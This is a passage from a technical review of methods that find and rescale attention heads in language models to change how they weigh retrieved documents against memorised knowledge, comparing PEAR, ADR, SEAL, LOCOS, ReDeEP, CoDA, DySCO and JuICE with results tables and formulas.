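The results for 10 and 30 heads differ by only two questions. The scores for 40 heads are also identical to those from removing all 40 on all three datasets, so these figures probably come from removing heads, not from learned coefficients. That would also explain why 10 heads score 24.17% here while ADR scores 26.83% in the main comparison.

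If so, removing ten heads gained 4 points, about half of ADR's gain in the main comparison. Learned coefficients may well be better than removal, but the paper does not compare the two against the same baseline.

### Do the two tasks find the same heads?

Both papers list the heads found in Llama 2 and Baichuan, so comparing the lists can show how much the result depends on the artificial task. Two lists of 30 heads drawn at random from Llama 2's 1,024 would share about 0.9 heads on average (30 × 30 / 1,024).

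| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Baichuan-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in PEAR's list | 30 | 21 |
| Heads in ADR's list | 30 | 30 |
| Heads in both | 12 | 9 |
| Expected by chance | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shared heads among the first ten in PEAR's list | 7 | 8 |

The overlap is too large to be a coincidence. PEAR's lists appear to run from the highest score to the lowest, and most of the shared heads are near the top. In Llama 2, seven of the first ten heads are also in ADR's list, compared with four of the next ten and one of the last ten. A few heads in each model therefore hinder copying in both random strings and simple sentences, while the rest of each list depends on the search method.

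PEAR and ADR may select different heads partly because they treat later heads differently. PEAR lets later heads react to a replacement, so an early head can score highly by changing what they do. ADR freezes the later heads, which excludes such effects. Consistent with this, ten of PEAR's 30 Llama 2 heads are in layers 7 to 12, counting from zero, compared with only one of ADR's, and all 12 shared heads are in layer 13 or later. The choice of intervention may therefore affect which heads are selected as much as the choice of task does.

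This comparison cannot show whether the two methods rescale the same heads. ADR rescales only ten of its 30 Llama 2 heads, and its list groups heads by layer, so we can't tell which ten. The paper doesn't give the learned coefficients either.

Detection can also vary between runs of a single method. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained a coefficient between 0 and 1, called a gate, for every head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They addressed a problem that also makes PEAR's coefficients harder to interpret. A coefficient can stay near 1 because the head is useful, or because the head makes no difference and nothing in training pushes the coefficient to change.

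To separate these cases, the researchers trained the gates twice from the same starting point. A small extra term in the loss pushed every gate towards 1 in the first run and towards 0 in the second. An irrelevant head's gate ends up high in the first run and low in the second, while a useful head's gate stays high in both and an interfering head's stays low in both. As a check, they switched heads off in order of their scores. Removing interfering heads made the correct text more probable, and removing useful heads made it less probable.

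They then repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds. These are the shares of heads in Llama 3.1 8B that counted as interfering:

| Task | In all ten repetitions | In at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On the syntax questions, more than half of the heads interfered in at least one repetition, but none did so in every repetition. Nam and colleagues conclude that several groups of heads can each perform a task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, so the same head can help one group and interfere with another.

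PEAR and ADR avoid some of this instability when they detect heads, because they change one head at a time and leave the others at full strength. But they then train all the coefficients together, as Nam and colleagues did. Neither paper reports whether training with another random seed gives similar coefficients. If the coefficients vary between seeds, the rescaled models might still perform equally well, but it would be risky to treat each coefficient as a measure of how much that head suppresses the context.

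### Learned coefficients on newer models

No published work appears to replicate PEAR or ADR on newer models. The closest test is *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to improve retrieval from long prompts. It skipped detection and trained a coefficient for every head in models including Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers first removed heads one at a time from LongChat-7B, an older model adapted for long prompts, and tested whether it could find a number in a long list of labelled lines. Removing a single head could raise or lower accuracy by 20 points or more. With prompts of 31,000 tokens, the model answered 32% correctly. Multiplying the outputs of all the apparently harmful heads by just 0.9 raised this to 56%, and also multiplying the helpful heads by 1.1 raised it further.

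Training the coefficients on 50 artificial examples raised accuracy to 80%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, also reached 80% but trained about 4,000 times as many numbers. So the model must already have been able to find the right line, and mainly needed its heads rebalanced. A finer version of SEAL, which scales each of the 128 numbers in a head's output separately, reached 88%.

Llama 3.1 8B improved even more on a test that asks for the most common words in a long list. At 32,000 tokens, using one coefficient per head raised its score from 2.6% to 95.8%. At 64,000 tokens, several times longer than the training examples, using one coefficient per head raised the score only from 0.1% to 21.8%. The finer version reached 95.7% at that length.

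These gains are much larger than PEAR's, but SEAL trained on artificial examples in the same format as each test, while PEAR trained on random strings of 100 tokens and was tested on ordinary questions about documents with thousands of tokens. Some of SEAL's gain may therefore come from learning the expected form of the answer. Lee and colleagues partly tested this by adding one worked example to LongChat's prompt, which raised accuracy on the list of numbers from 32% to only 50%.

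The coefficients trained on finding common words also helped the model find frequent words in a slightly different kind of list, but they did not help much with tracking the values of variables through a long text. This is a reason to doubt PEAR and ADR's assumption that one artificial task can find the right coefficients for every use of retrieved documents.

Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary document questions, training LongChat's coefficients on 50 real trivia questions with passages. Two of the three datasets that PEAR used improved clearly:

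| Dataset | LongChat-7B | With one SEAL coefficient per head | Change | PEAR's change in Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.89 | 23.92 | +0.03 | +5.5 |
| MuSiQue | 14.49 | 18.58 | +4.09 | +2.0 |
| Qasper | 29.16 | 35.56 | +6.40 | +1.0 |

SEAL had almost no effect on the dataset where PEAR gained most, and its own largest gain came where PEAR had little effect. SEAL's scores fell slightly on two other datasets. The models and training data were different, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a method's average gain is a poor predictor of its gain on a particular kind of question.

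In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) also used learned gates, but to look for heads that make Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B give wrong answers with high confidence. They sorted a small set of multiple-choice questions, typically fewer than 50, by whether the model answered correctly and whether it was confident. They then trained gates on each group with the method of Nam and colleagues, and used the results to choose heads that supported confident wrong answers or did not support confident right ones.

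Here the gates served only to choose the heads. The final change completely removed usually six to eight heads, and it applied to every question. Ren and colleagues report that the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely on five sets of questions, with no loss of accuracy. The roles of heads varied considerably between repetitions in the earlier work, so choosing heads from so few questions could give a different set each time.

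Their experiments did not involve conflicts with retrieved documents, but confidence matters for PEAR and ADR too. The best-understood suppressing head in GPT-2 small reduces overconfidence, so weakening such heads could make a model more certain of whatever it copies, right or wrong. Both papers measured how often the answers were correct, but not how confident the model was in its mistakes.

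## Strengthening the heads that read the context

PEAR and ADR mostly weaken heads that hinder the model from using the context. The opposite approach is to find and strengthen retrieval heads, which carry information from the relevant part of the context to the point where the model produces its answer. There are now several good ways to find these heads, but there is much less evidence that strengthening them improves answers.

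### Heads that copy from the context

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for retrieval heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by repeating that sentence. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

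Each time the model generates a token, a head gets credit if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is identical to the generated token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of the heads in models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families qualified, while between 45% and 73% scored zero. The scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so a list of the base model's retrieval heads should remain useful after fine-tuning.

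Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while removing random heads lowered scores much less. When only some of the retrieval heads were removed, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. When more were removed, the answer was made up, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B on questions about recent news articles that it could not have memorised. Removing retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%. Removal made little difference when the model answered exam questions directly from memory, but it reduced performance much more when the model reasoned step by step, probably because the model then has to refer back to the question and its earlier steps.

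### Heads that convey meaning without copying

The retrieval score counts only cases where the word a head reads is also the word the model writes. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who lives in France. A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki", because earlier layers have mixed information about Yuki into the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". This head helps retrieve the answer, but its retrieval score is zero.

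*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* measured this problem with NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the sentences that answer them. The top head's retrieval score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but 0.03 on NoLiMa.

The study's own method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes. It applies direct logit attribution to each source token separately. With the last token at position *i* and the right answer *y*, what the head brings from token *j* adds this much to the answer's logit:

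$$c_j = u_y \cdot \left(A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

LOCOS then compares the relevant passage *P*, which has *n* tokens, with the rest of the *N*-token prompt:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j \in P} c_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin P} c_j$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to the length of the passage. Subtracting the scaled sum cancels whatever the head adds no matter where it reads, such as a general preference for common words. The final score is an average over the answer tokens of prompts the model answered correctly.

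The paper illustrates this with invented numbers. A 12-token passage in a 3,000-token prompt adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, but an average of only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores the difference, about 4.5. A head can therefore score highly even if most of its support for the answer comes from outside the passage.

To disable a head, the researchers replaced its query with a fixed average. The head's attention then no longer depended on the question, and it read the prompt almost evenly. The paper calls this mean ablation, although the usual method replaces the head's output. These are the results of disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, measured with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1:

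| How the researchers chose the 50 heads | NoLiMa score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, measured on needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the passage compared with the rest of the prompt | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads never brought the score below 0.358. The attention-based version in the fourth row makes the same comparison with the rest of the prompt as LOCOS but does not measure the heads' output. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the best retrieval score, so the comparison matters about as much as measuring the output. In Gemma 3 27B, the attention-based version worked better than LOCOS, possibly because LOCOS misses effects that pass through later layers. Disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118 with the attention-based version and 0.369 with LOCOS.

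Disabling the 50 lowest-scoring heads barely changed the results, although these heads also support the right answer, mainly from outside the passage. The researchers ran this test because LOCOS picks heads that raise the right answer's logit, so disabling those heads would be expected to hurt performance anyway.

Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B mostly damaged retrieval. The model still recalled facts from memory and solved sums such as 47 + 23 about as well as before. It has to read the numbers in those sums from the prompt, so these heads are not necessary for every use of the context. But accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, one of the datasets in PEAR's tests, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to follow objects through a long story.

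Results on other models were more mixed. In both Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 3.1 32B, disabling heads chosen by the older retrieval score reduced performance on MuSiQue more than disabling those chosen by LOCOS. Heads that copy words directly therefore still matter for ordinary questions about documents. The rankings of individual heads are also uncertain. When the researchers ranked Qwen3-8B's heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same.

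### Strengthening heads when an answer looks unsupported

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, detected and repaired unsupported answers in retrieval-augmented generation using heads that read the context. They studied cases where the retrieved document is accurate but the model contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. Their repair method, AARF, strengthens copying heads and weakens certain MLPs. They identified copying heads from the heads' weights, by estimating whether each head tends to raise the logit of a word it attends to.

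The method follows these steps for every token the model generates:

1. **Measure use of the document.** For each selected copying head, take the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention and average their final-layer vectors. The cosine similarity between this average and the generated token's own final-layer vector is the head's context score, *E*.
2. **Measure use of memory.** For each selected MLP, convert the residual stream into word probabilities just before and just after the MLP. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the memory score, *P*. A large distance suggests that the MLP is adding memorised information.
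3. **Combine the scores.** The hallucination score is

$$H = a\sum_{\text{MLPs}} P - b\sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

where *a* and *b* are positive weights.

4. **Compare *H* with a threshold.** If *H* is at or below the threshold, leave the model alone. If it is above, multiply the copying heads' outputs by a number greater than 1 and the MLPs' outputs by a number less than 1, then compute the token's probabilities with these changes.

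On RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people have checked against the retrieved text, the multipliers were 5 for the heads and 0.2 for the MLPs. On Dolly, a second dataset, they were 2 and 0.5. Most prompts need no repair, so the threshold should avoid some of the harm of changing the model on every prompt, as long as the score accurately identifies the prompts that need repair.

The score was moderately good at this. Given one supported and one unsupported answer from RAGTruth, it ranked the unsupported one as more suspicious 73% of the time for Llama 2 7B, 82% for Llama 2 13B and 75% for Llama 3 8B. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are for whole answers, so they do not measure how often the repair, which acts on single tokens, is applied to the right ones.

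The evidence for the repair itself is weaker. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare answers with and without the repair, and concluded only that it reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". They did not test strengthening the heads without also weakening the MLPs. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, their detector used three heads and 30 of the model's 32 MLPs. If the repair used the same components, it mostly changed the MLPs, so any benefit is little evidence that strengthening the heads helps.

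Sun and colleagues also checked where Llama 2 7B was attending when it made unsupported statements. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the most-attended part of the document was the relevant one. So the model had usually attended to the right evidence, but the information was lost later. They suggest that copy suppression may be partly responsible, and see this as a reason to strengthen the copying heads. But a suppressing head responds to words that other components already predict, so stronger copying could also cause stronger suppression.

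### CoDA: changing which words a head reads

Multiplying a head's output strengthens everything the head reads, including any distractors. *CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the attention weights, so that a head takes more from some tokens and less from others. It first finds the layers where the balance of context and memory scores differs most between supported and unsupported statements. These are mostly middle to late layers. In these layers, it averages the attention weights over all heads and selects the few context tokens that receive the most attention, called anchors.

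Within each head, CoDA then measures how similar every token's value vector is to those of the anchors and rescales the result to a number *s* between 0 and 1. It multiplies the token's attention weight by

$$w = m + (2-2m)\,\sigma\big(\tau(s-0.5)\big)$$

Here *m* is the smallest possible multiplier, τ controls how sharply the multiplier changes, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If *m* is 0.5, the multipliers lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and a token with *s* = 0.5 keeps its original weight. The formula multiplies the weights after the softmax and does not make them add up to 1 again, so the overall size of a head's output can change too.

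CoDA acts on every token, with no threshold, and has no separate check that the anchors are relevant to the question. If a distractor receives the most attention, CoDA may strengthen it.

Shi and colleagues tested CoDA on six sets of questions with retrieved passages. The table gives the percentage of statements in the answers that the passage supports:

| Dataset | Unchanged model | ReDeEP | CoDA |
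|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| Natural Questions | 53.1 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| NewsQA | 60.3 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| SearchQA | 66.8 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| **Average** | **63.4** | **68.1** | **72.0** |

These figures support ReDeEP's repair more clearly than its own paper does, although the repair slightly lowered the result on TriviaQA. CoDA outperformed the unchanged model on all six datasets. The CoDA paper says it was also the best method on all six, but the paper's results show other methods slightly ahead on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

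GPT-4o also preferred CoDA's answers to ReDeEP's in 56% to 61% of comparisons on RAGTruth, depending on the model. The paper describes five comparisons from a human evaluation, and some of the preferences were unrelated to accuracy. In one case, both answers gave 1994 as the year Finland established a formal relationship with NATO, and evaluators preferred CoDA's because it added a sentence repeating the year. In another, they preferred CoDA's answer because it put a robot's name in quotation marks. Only one of the five cases involved an invented claim that CoDA avoided, and in another ReDeEP's answer was better.

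CoDA made answers take 15% to 17% longer to generate in the main timing test.

### DySCO: using a few heads to direct the rest

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a long list of connections between points and asked it to find a path from one point to another. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. But at most steps, its retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5%. The heads were attending to the right place, but too weakly, because the rest of the prompt took up more of their attention as it grew.

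DySCO finds these heads with a method from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. It gives each head the total attention from the words of a question to the words of the relevant document:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \in \text{question}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{document}} A_{ij}$$

The top 1% to 2% of heads count as retrieval heads. This selection method doesn't require copying, but unlike LOCOS it doesn't examine a head's output. Zhang and colleagues used the heads' attention to select the most relevant parts of long texts and gave the model only those parts, which improved results by over 10% on two reasoning benchmarks. The improvement came from shortening the prompt, without strengthening any head.

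DySCO keeps the full prompt. For every token it generates, it does the following:

1. Run the model only as far as the layers that contain the retrieval heads, and average those heads' attention weights. Blend the result with the averages from earlier steps to make it more stable.
2. Rank the tokens by this average and select the highest-ranked ones until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a limit of several thousand tokens.
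3. Run the whole model with log β added to the attention scores of the selected tokens, in every head and before the softmax.

Adding log β multiplies a token's weight by β before the weights are normalised to add up to 1. If the selected tokens have a share *a* of a head's attention, their new share is

$$a' = \frac{\beta a}{1+(\beta-1)a}$$

With β = 2.5, a share of 10% rises to about 22%. The retrieval heads only select the tokens, and the increase applies to all heads.

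With prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points on MRCR, a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. The model also gained 6.7 points on LongBench v2, which has harder questions about long documents, and 3.5 points on checking claims about whole books. The MRCR result may slightly overstate the benefit because Ye and colleagues chose the method's settings on that test. They used at most 264 questions from LongBench v2, so the gain there amounts to at most 18 more correct answers.

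DySCO barely helped the larger Qwen3-32B on tests where models had to answer without reasoning first, raising its average from 50.8 to 51.0. On LongBench v2, Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with DySCO when it had to answer immediately. The method seems most useful when a model needs different parts of a long prompt at different stages of its reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads matters by replacing the retrieval heads with random ones. They also tried selecting the tokens once at the start and keeping the same selection throughout. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

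| Version | LongBench v2, up to 64,000 tokens | Finding a path, 16,000 tokens | Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Fixed selection of tokens | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

Almost all of the gain on the path task depended on using retrieval heads, but using random heads still gave nearly half of the gain on LongBench v2. Random heads also attend to relevant text to some extent, so an improvement over the unchanged model does not by itself show that the selected heads are more effective than random ones.

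DySCO's main drawback is that it slows generation. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it slowed Qwen3-8B from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second. Total computation rises by only a few per cent, because most of it goes into processing the prompt, which DySCO doesn't change.

The three methods intervene at different points:

| Method | What it multiplies | When it acts | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP's repair | Outputs of copying heads (by 2 or 5) and of selected MLPs (by 0.5 or 0.2) | When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold | Mainly scoring every token |
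| CoDA | Attention weights in selected layers | At every token | 15% to 17% longer per answer |
| DySCO | Attention to selected tokens in all heads, usually by 2 or 2.5 before normalisation | At every generated token | About 1.7 times as long to generate text |

### Why strengthening a necessary head may not help

Removing a head does not show what strengthening it would do, partly because removal experiments mostly use prompts that the model already answers correctly. LOCOS excludes prompts that the model gets wrong when it scores heads. A repair has to work on those prompts, where the same heads may behave differently.

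Suppose a retrieval head adds 3 to the logit of "London" when the model follows the prompt. Removing the head could easily change the answer. On a prompt where the model fails, the head might add only 0.1, and multiplying its output by 5 would raise this to just 0.5. If the head instead reads a distractor and adds 2 to a wrong answer's logit, the same multiplier raises that to 10.

When models invented an answer on the needle test, Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. In other cases, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. Strengthening their outputs would not supply the missing fact in either case. In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that the relevant passage usually did receive the most attention. Strengthening is more promising there, but the result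 still depends on what later layers do with the extra signal.

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026) comes closer to a test of strengthening. The researchers removed heads found with Zhang and colleagues' method, which made the right answer less probable, then restored the heads' outputs from an undamaged run. This recovered much of the lost probability, and in some cases nearly all of it, while restoring other heads did not. The heads therefore carry information about the answer. But when a model fails by itself, there is no undamaged run to take outputs from, and multiplying a head's poor output does not correct it.

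Direct evidence on strengthening head outputs is limited and mixed. Strengthening helped only a little in Pythia-1.4b, and in LongChat-7B it added to the gain from weakening harmful heads. A clearer test would multiply only the outputs of LOCOS's top heads, on questions the model had answered wrongly despite having the right document. It would also apply the same multiplier to random heads for comparison, since DySCO's results show that even a poor choice of heads can produce part of a gain.

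## Heads whose role depends on the input

PH3 removes the same heads and PEAR uses the same coefficients for every prompt. Both methods rely on the assumption that a head that favours memory on one prompt will also favour it on the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this assumption in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* and found that some influential heads switch between favouring memory and favouring context when the false statement is lengthened from a sentence to a paragraph.

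### Three versions of the same question

Most of their analysis uses questions about capitals and a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. They wrote each question in three versions:

- **Clean prompt.** The prompt contains no false statement and simply breaks off after "The name of the capital city of France is".
- **One-sentence conflict.** A sentence giving Beijing as the capital of France comes first, followed by the same unfinished sentence.
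- **Coherent conflict.** A short paragraph describes Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France, and the question follows.

Gemma gave the true capital 94.1% of the time on clean prompts, 15.1% in one-sentence conflicts and 1.1% in coherent conflicts.

The researchers then removed the attention, the MLP or both from one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the true capital less probable on clean prompts and more probable in coherent conflicts, while results were mixed in one-sentence conflicts. Removing the attention made the true capital more probable in all three versions of the prompt for only six of Gemma's 26 layers, and removing the MLP did so for only one.

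This is weak evidence that components change roles. The true capital starts with a high probability on clean prompts and a probability near zero in coherent conflicts, so almost any damage to the model would lower that probability in the first case and raise it in the second.

### Heads that switch sides

The results for single heads are more convincing. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false city in one-sentence conflicts, and removed the same heads in coherent conflicts. The table shows the changes in probability:

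| Head removed | False city: one sentence | False city: coherent | True capital: one sentence | True capital: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

In one-sentence conflicts, all four heads act as memory heads, because removing them makes the model more likely to answer with the false city. In coherent conflicts, heads 9.3 and 13.5 act as context heads. The paper calls all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context, which is the opposite of the term's usual meaning.

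Part of this reversal could again come from the starting probabilities, since the false city has more room to fall than to rise in coherent conflicts. But the result for head 15.6 shows that it had room to rise by at least 0.08. Also, about half of the probability the false city lost went to the true capital, which had started at only about 0.03. Logit differences would be a better test because they have no upper limit.

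It is also unclear which feature of the paragraph reverses the heads' role. The paragraph is more persuasive than the single sentence, but it is also longer, names Beijing three times and ends with a question and the start of an answer. Length alone can change how often a model answers from its context. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between a false statement and the question. Context answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell in many other models, by up to 39 points.

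### Why removing ten heads can do less than removing three

Li and colleagues also tested whether the effects of several removals add up. Using a few coherent conflicts, they ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the true capital. They then removed the best heads together on the remaining questions:

| Heads removed | Probability of the true capital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
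| Best 1 | 0.12 |
| Best 3 | 0.24 |
| Best 10 | 0.14 |

Each removal had helped by itself, yet the last seven together undid almost half of the gain.

Heads can interfere in this way because later heads take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing an early head can change which tokens a later head attends to and what information it gets from them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) measures an example of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the model's later heads is an induction head, which attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. After the researchers removed a head in layer 13, the induction head still attended to such tokens, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the ones from the right context.

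Two removals that each help on their own can work against each other when combined. As a toy example, suppose early head A makes later head B attend to "London", so that B adds 3 to the logit of "London". Without A, head B attends to "Poland" and adds 2 to the logit of "Warsaw". The rest of the model gives "London" a logit 1 higher than that of "Warsaw".

| Change | What B adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
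| None | 3 to "London" | "London" leads by 4 |
| Remove A | 2 to "Warsaw" | "Warsaw" leads by 1 |
| Remove B | Nothing | "London" leads by 1 |
| Remove both | Nothing | "London" leads by 1 |

Both removals help "Warsaw" when made alone. But once A is gone, B supports "Warsaw", so removing B as well does harm.

The same problem occurs with features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separate network has learned to pick out. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) strengthened such features in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, strengthening certain single features corrected more answers that ignored the document than strengthening all the selected features together. Eight features chosen partly for how they activate one another did better than any single one of them. Combining changes can therefore work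 well, but ranking them by their individual effects is a poor way to choose which to combine.

### How JuICE uses two runs

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It can promote either memory or context, and works as follows:

1. Take four example questions, each in all three versions. Strengthen and weaken every head separately by several amounts, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
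2. Discard any head whose change lowers that probability in any of the three versions.
3. Keep the best remaining heads, with one list to strengthen and another to weaken. Each list has five heads in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.
4. Run the model normally on a new prompt and store the outputs of the listed heads.
5. Run it again on the same prompt, adding a scaled copy of each stored output to the head's new output.

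If $h^{(1)}$ is a head's output in the first run and $h^{(2)}$ its output in the second, the head contributes

$$h' = h^{(2)} + \beta\,h^{(1)}$$

The coefficient β is between 0 and 5 for heads on the first list and between −3 and 0 for heads on the second. The researchers chose its values using a validation set, so the method needs more labelled data than the four examples. With Gemma, even one example was enough to find good heads.

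The JuICE paper compares its method with a single-run version, JuNE ("Just Run Once"), which selects heads in the same way but multiplies their current output by 1 + β. If only one head is altered, the two methods give the same result, because nothing before that head has changed, so $h^{(2)} = h^{(1)}$. The methods differ only for heads that come after another altered head.

In the toy example with β = −1 for both A and B, JuICE cancels A, so B now adds 2 to "Warsaw". JuICE then subtracts B's stored output, which had added 3 to "London". "Warsaw" leads by 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, whereas removing both heads in a single run leaves "London" ahead.

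### Results when promoting memory

The researchers tested the method on six base models with up to 8 billion parameters: Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo, Phi-2 and StableLM 2. Six datasets covered capitals, athletes' sports, authors, official languages, and companies' founders and headquarters. The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over all models and datasets:

| Method | Clean | One-sentence conflict | Coherent conflict |
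|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 73.1 | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| Instruction to ignore the context | 73.1 | 33.6 | 10.0 |
| PH3, heads chosen with 200 examples | 70.0 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| PH3, heads chosen with 4 examples | 69.1 | 57.4 | 24.3 |
| JuNE | 73.2 | 66.1 | 59.4 |
| JuICE | 75.9 | 74.1 | 70.2 |

In coherent conflicts, JuICE beats the better version of PH3 by 30 points. JuNE accounts for 19 of these, so most of the lead comes from choosing heads that help in every version and from rescaling them instead of only removing them. The second run adds the other 11. In one-sentence conflicts, the second run accounts for a larger share of JuICE's lead, 8 of 11 points.

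PH3 may have been at a disadvantage in the comparison with JuICE. Li and colleagues report removing 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 heads, whereas Jin and colleagues removed 1% to 15% of all heads, or up to about 150 in Llama 2 7B. Unless Li and colleagues meant percentages, their version of PH3 removed far fewer heads than the original. PH3 still came within half a point of JuICE on one-sentence conflicts in Llama 2 and slightly outperformed it in OLMo.

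The heads JuICE selected using only facts about capital cities transferred well to other facts. On one-sentence conflicts about company headquarters, JuICE raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.7% to 60.0%, close to the model's 64.2% on clean prompts, while PH3 raised it to 22.4%.

The paper also concludes that JuICE makes models more factual when there is no conflict. But about nine tenths of the average gain on clean prompts comes from questions about authors. StableLM 2 improved from 6.3% to 56.2% on those questions, while scores on most other datasets barely changed. The model must already have known many of the authors, so JuICE may have helped mainly by making it give a name immediately.

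Rewording the prompts, for example by adding "According to the textbook", reduced the benefit of JuICE. Llama 3's accuracy with JuICE fell from about 84% to 71% in both kinds of conflict, but the unchanged model scored below 2% on the reworded conflicts.

### Results when promoting context

To test the opposite direction, Li and colleagues used five datasets where the prompt determines the correct answer. NQ-Swap pairs real questions with passages in which a false answer replaces the true one. The other four contain tasks that go against a familiar pattern, such as completing "Better late than" with "early".

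JuICE raised the average score across the six models from 41.7% to 59.7%. PH3 reached 52.7% and JuNE only 50.3%, so JuICE's lead over PH3 here comes from the second run.

Scores rose by 39 points on proverb endings, the task the researchers used to choose the heads, but by an average of 13 points on the other four tasks. On NQ-Swap, the dataset closest to retrieval-augmented generation, JuICE raised accuracy from 22.3% to 35.6%. Context-aware decoding reached 40.1%, and it also needs two runs but no list of heads.

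### The cost of the second run

The paper says JuICE may slightly slow the model and use more memory, but gives no timings. A complete second run roughly doubles the computation for each prediction, although a program could reuse the first run's results for the layers before the first altered head. JuICE also can't store its changes in the weights as PEAR does, because the outputs it saves are different for every prompt.

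Removing heads in a single run takes much less time. *CRAFT* (2026) timed this in two models that answer questions about medical images, using one example for each. A run that skipped six heads in one model took 0.5% longer than a normal run, and a run that skipped ten in the other took 7% longer.

### A theoretical model of a head with two roles

Li and colleagues used a very small transformer to explain how one head can help both to recall stored facts and to copy from the context. The model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it learns two tasks. In factual recall, it gives the stored answer for a subject. In induction, it finds an earlier occurrence of a trigger word and repeats the word that followed. Every prompt in both tasks ends with the trigger word, so a prompt containing both a subject and an earlier trigger word creates a conflict between the stored answer and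 the word to be copied.

The first head labels each token with the identity of the previous one. The second head uses these labels to find the word to repeat, but it also attends to the subject. Its logits for the two answers in a prompt of *T* tokens are approximately

$$\text{context} = \frac{C_3\,e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}, \qquad \text{memory} = \frac{C_4\,e^{C_2}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}$$

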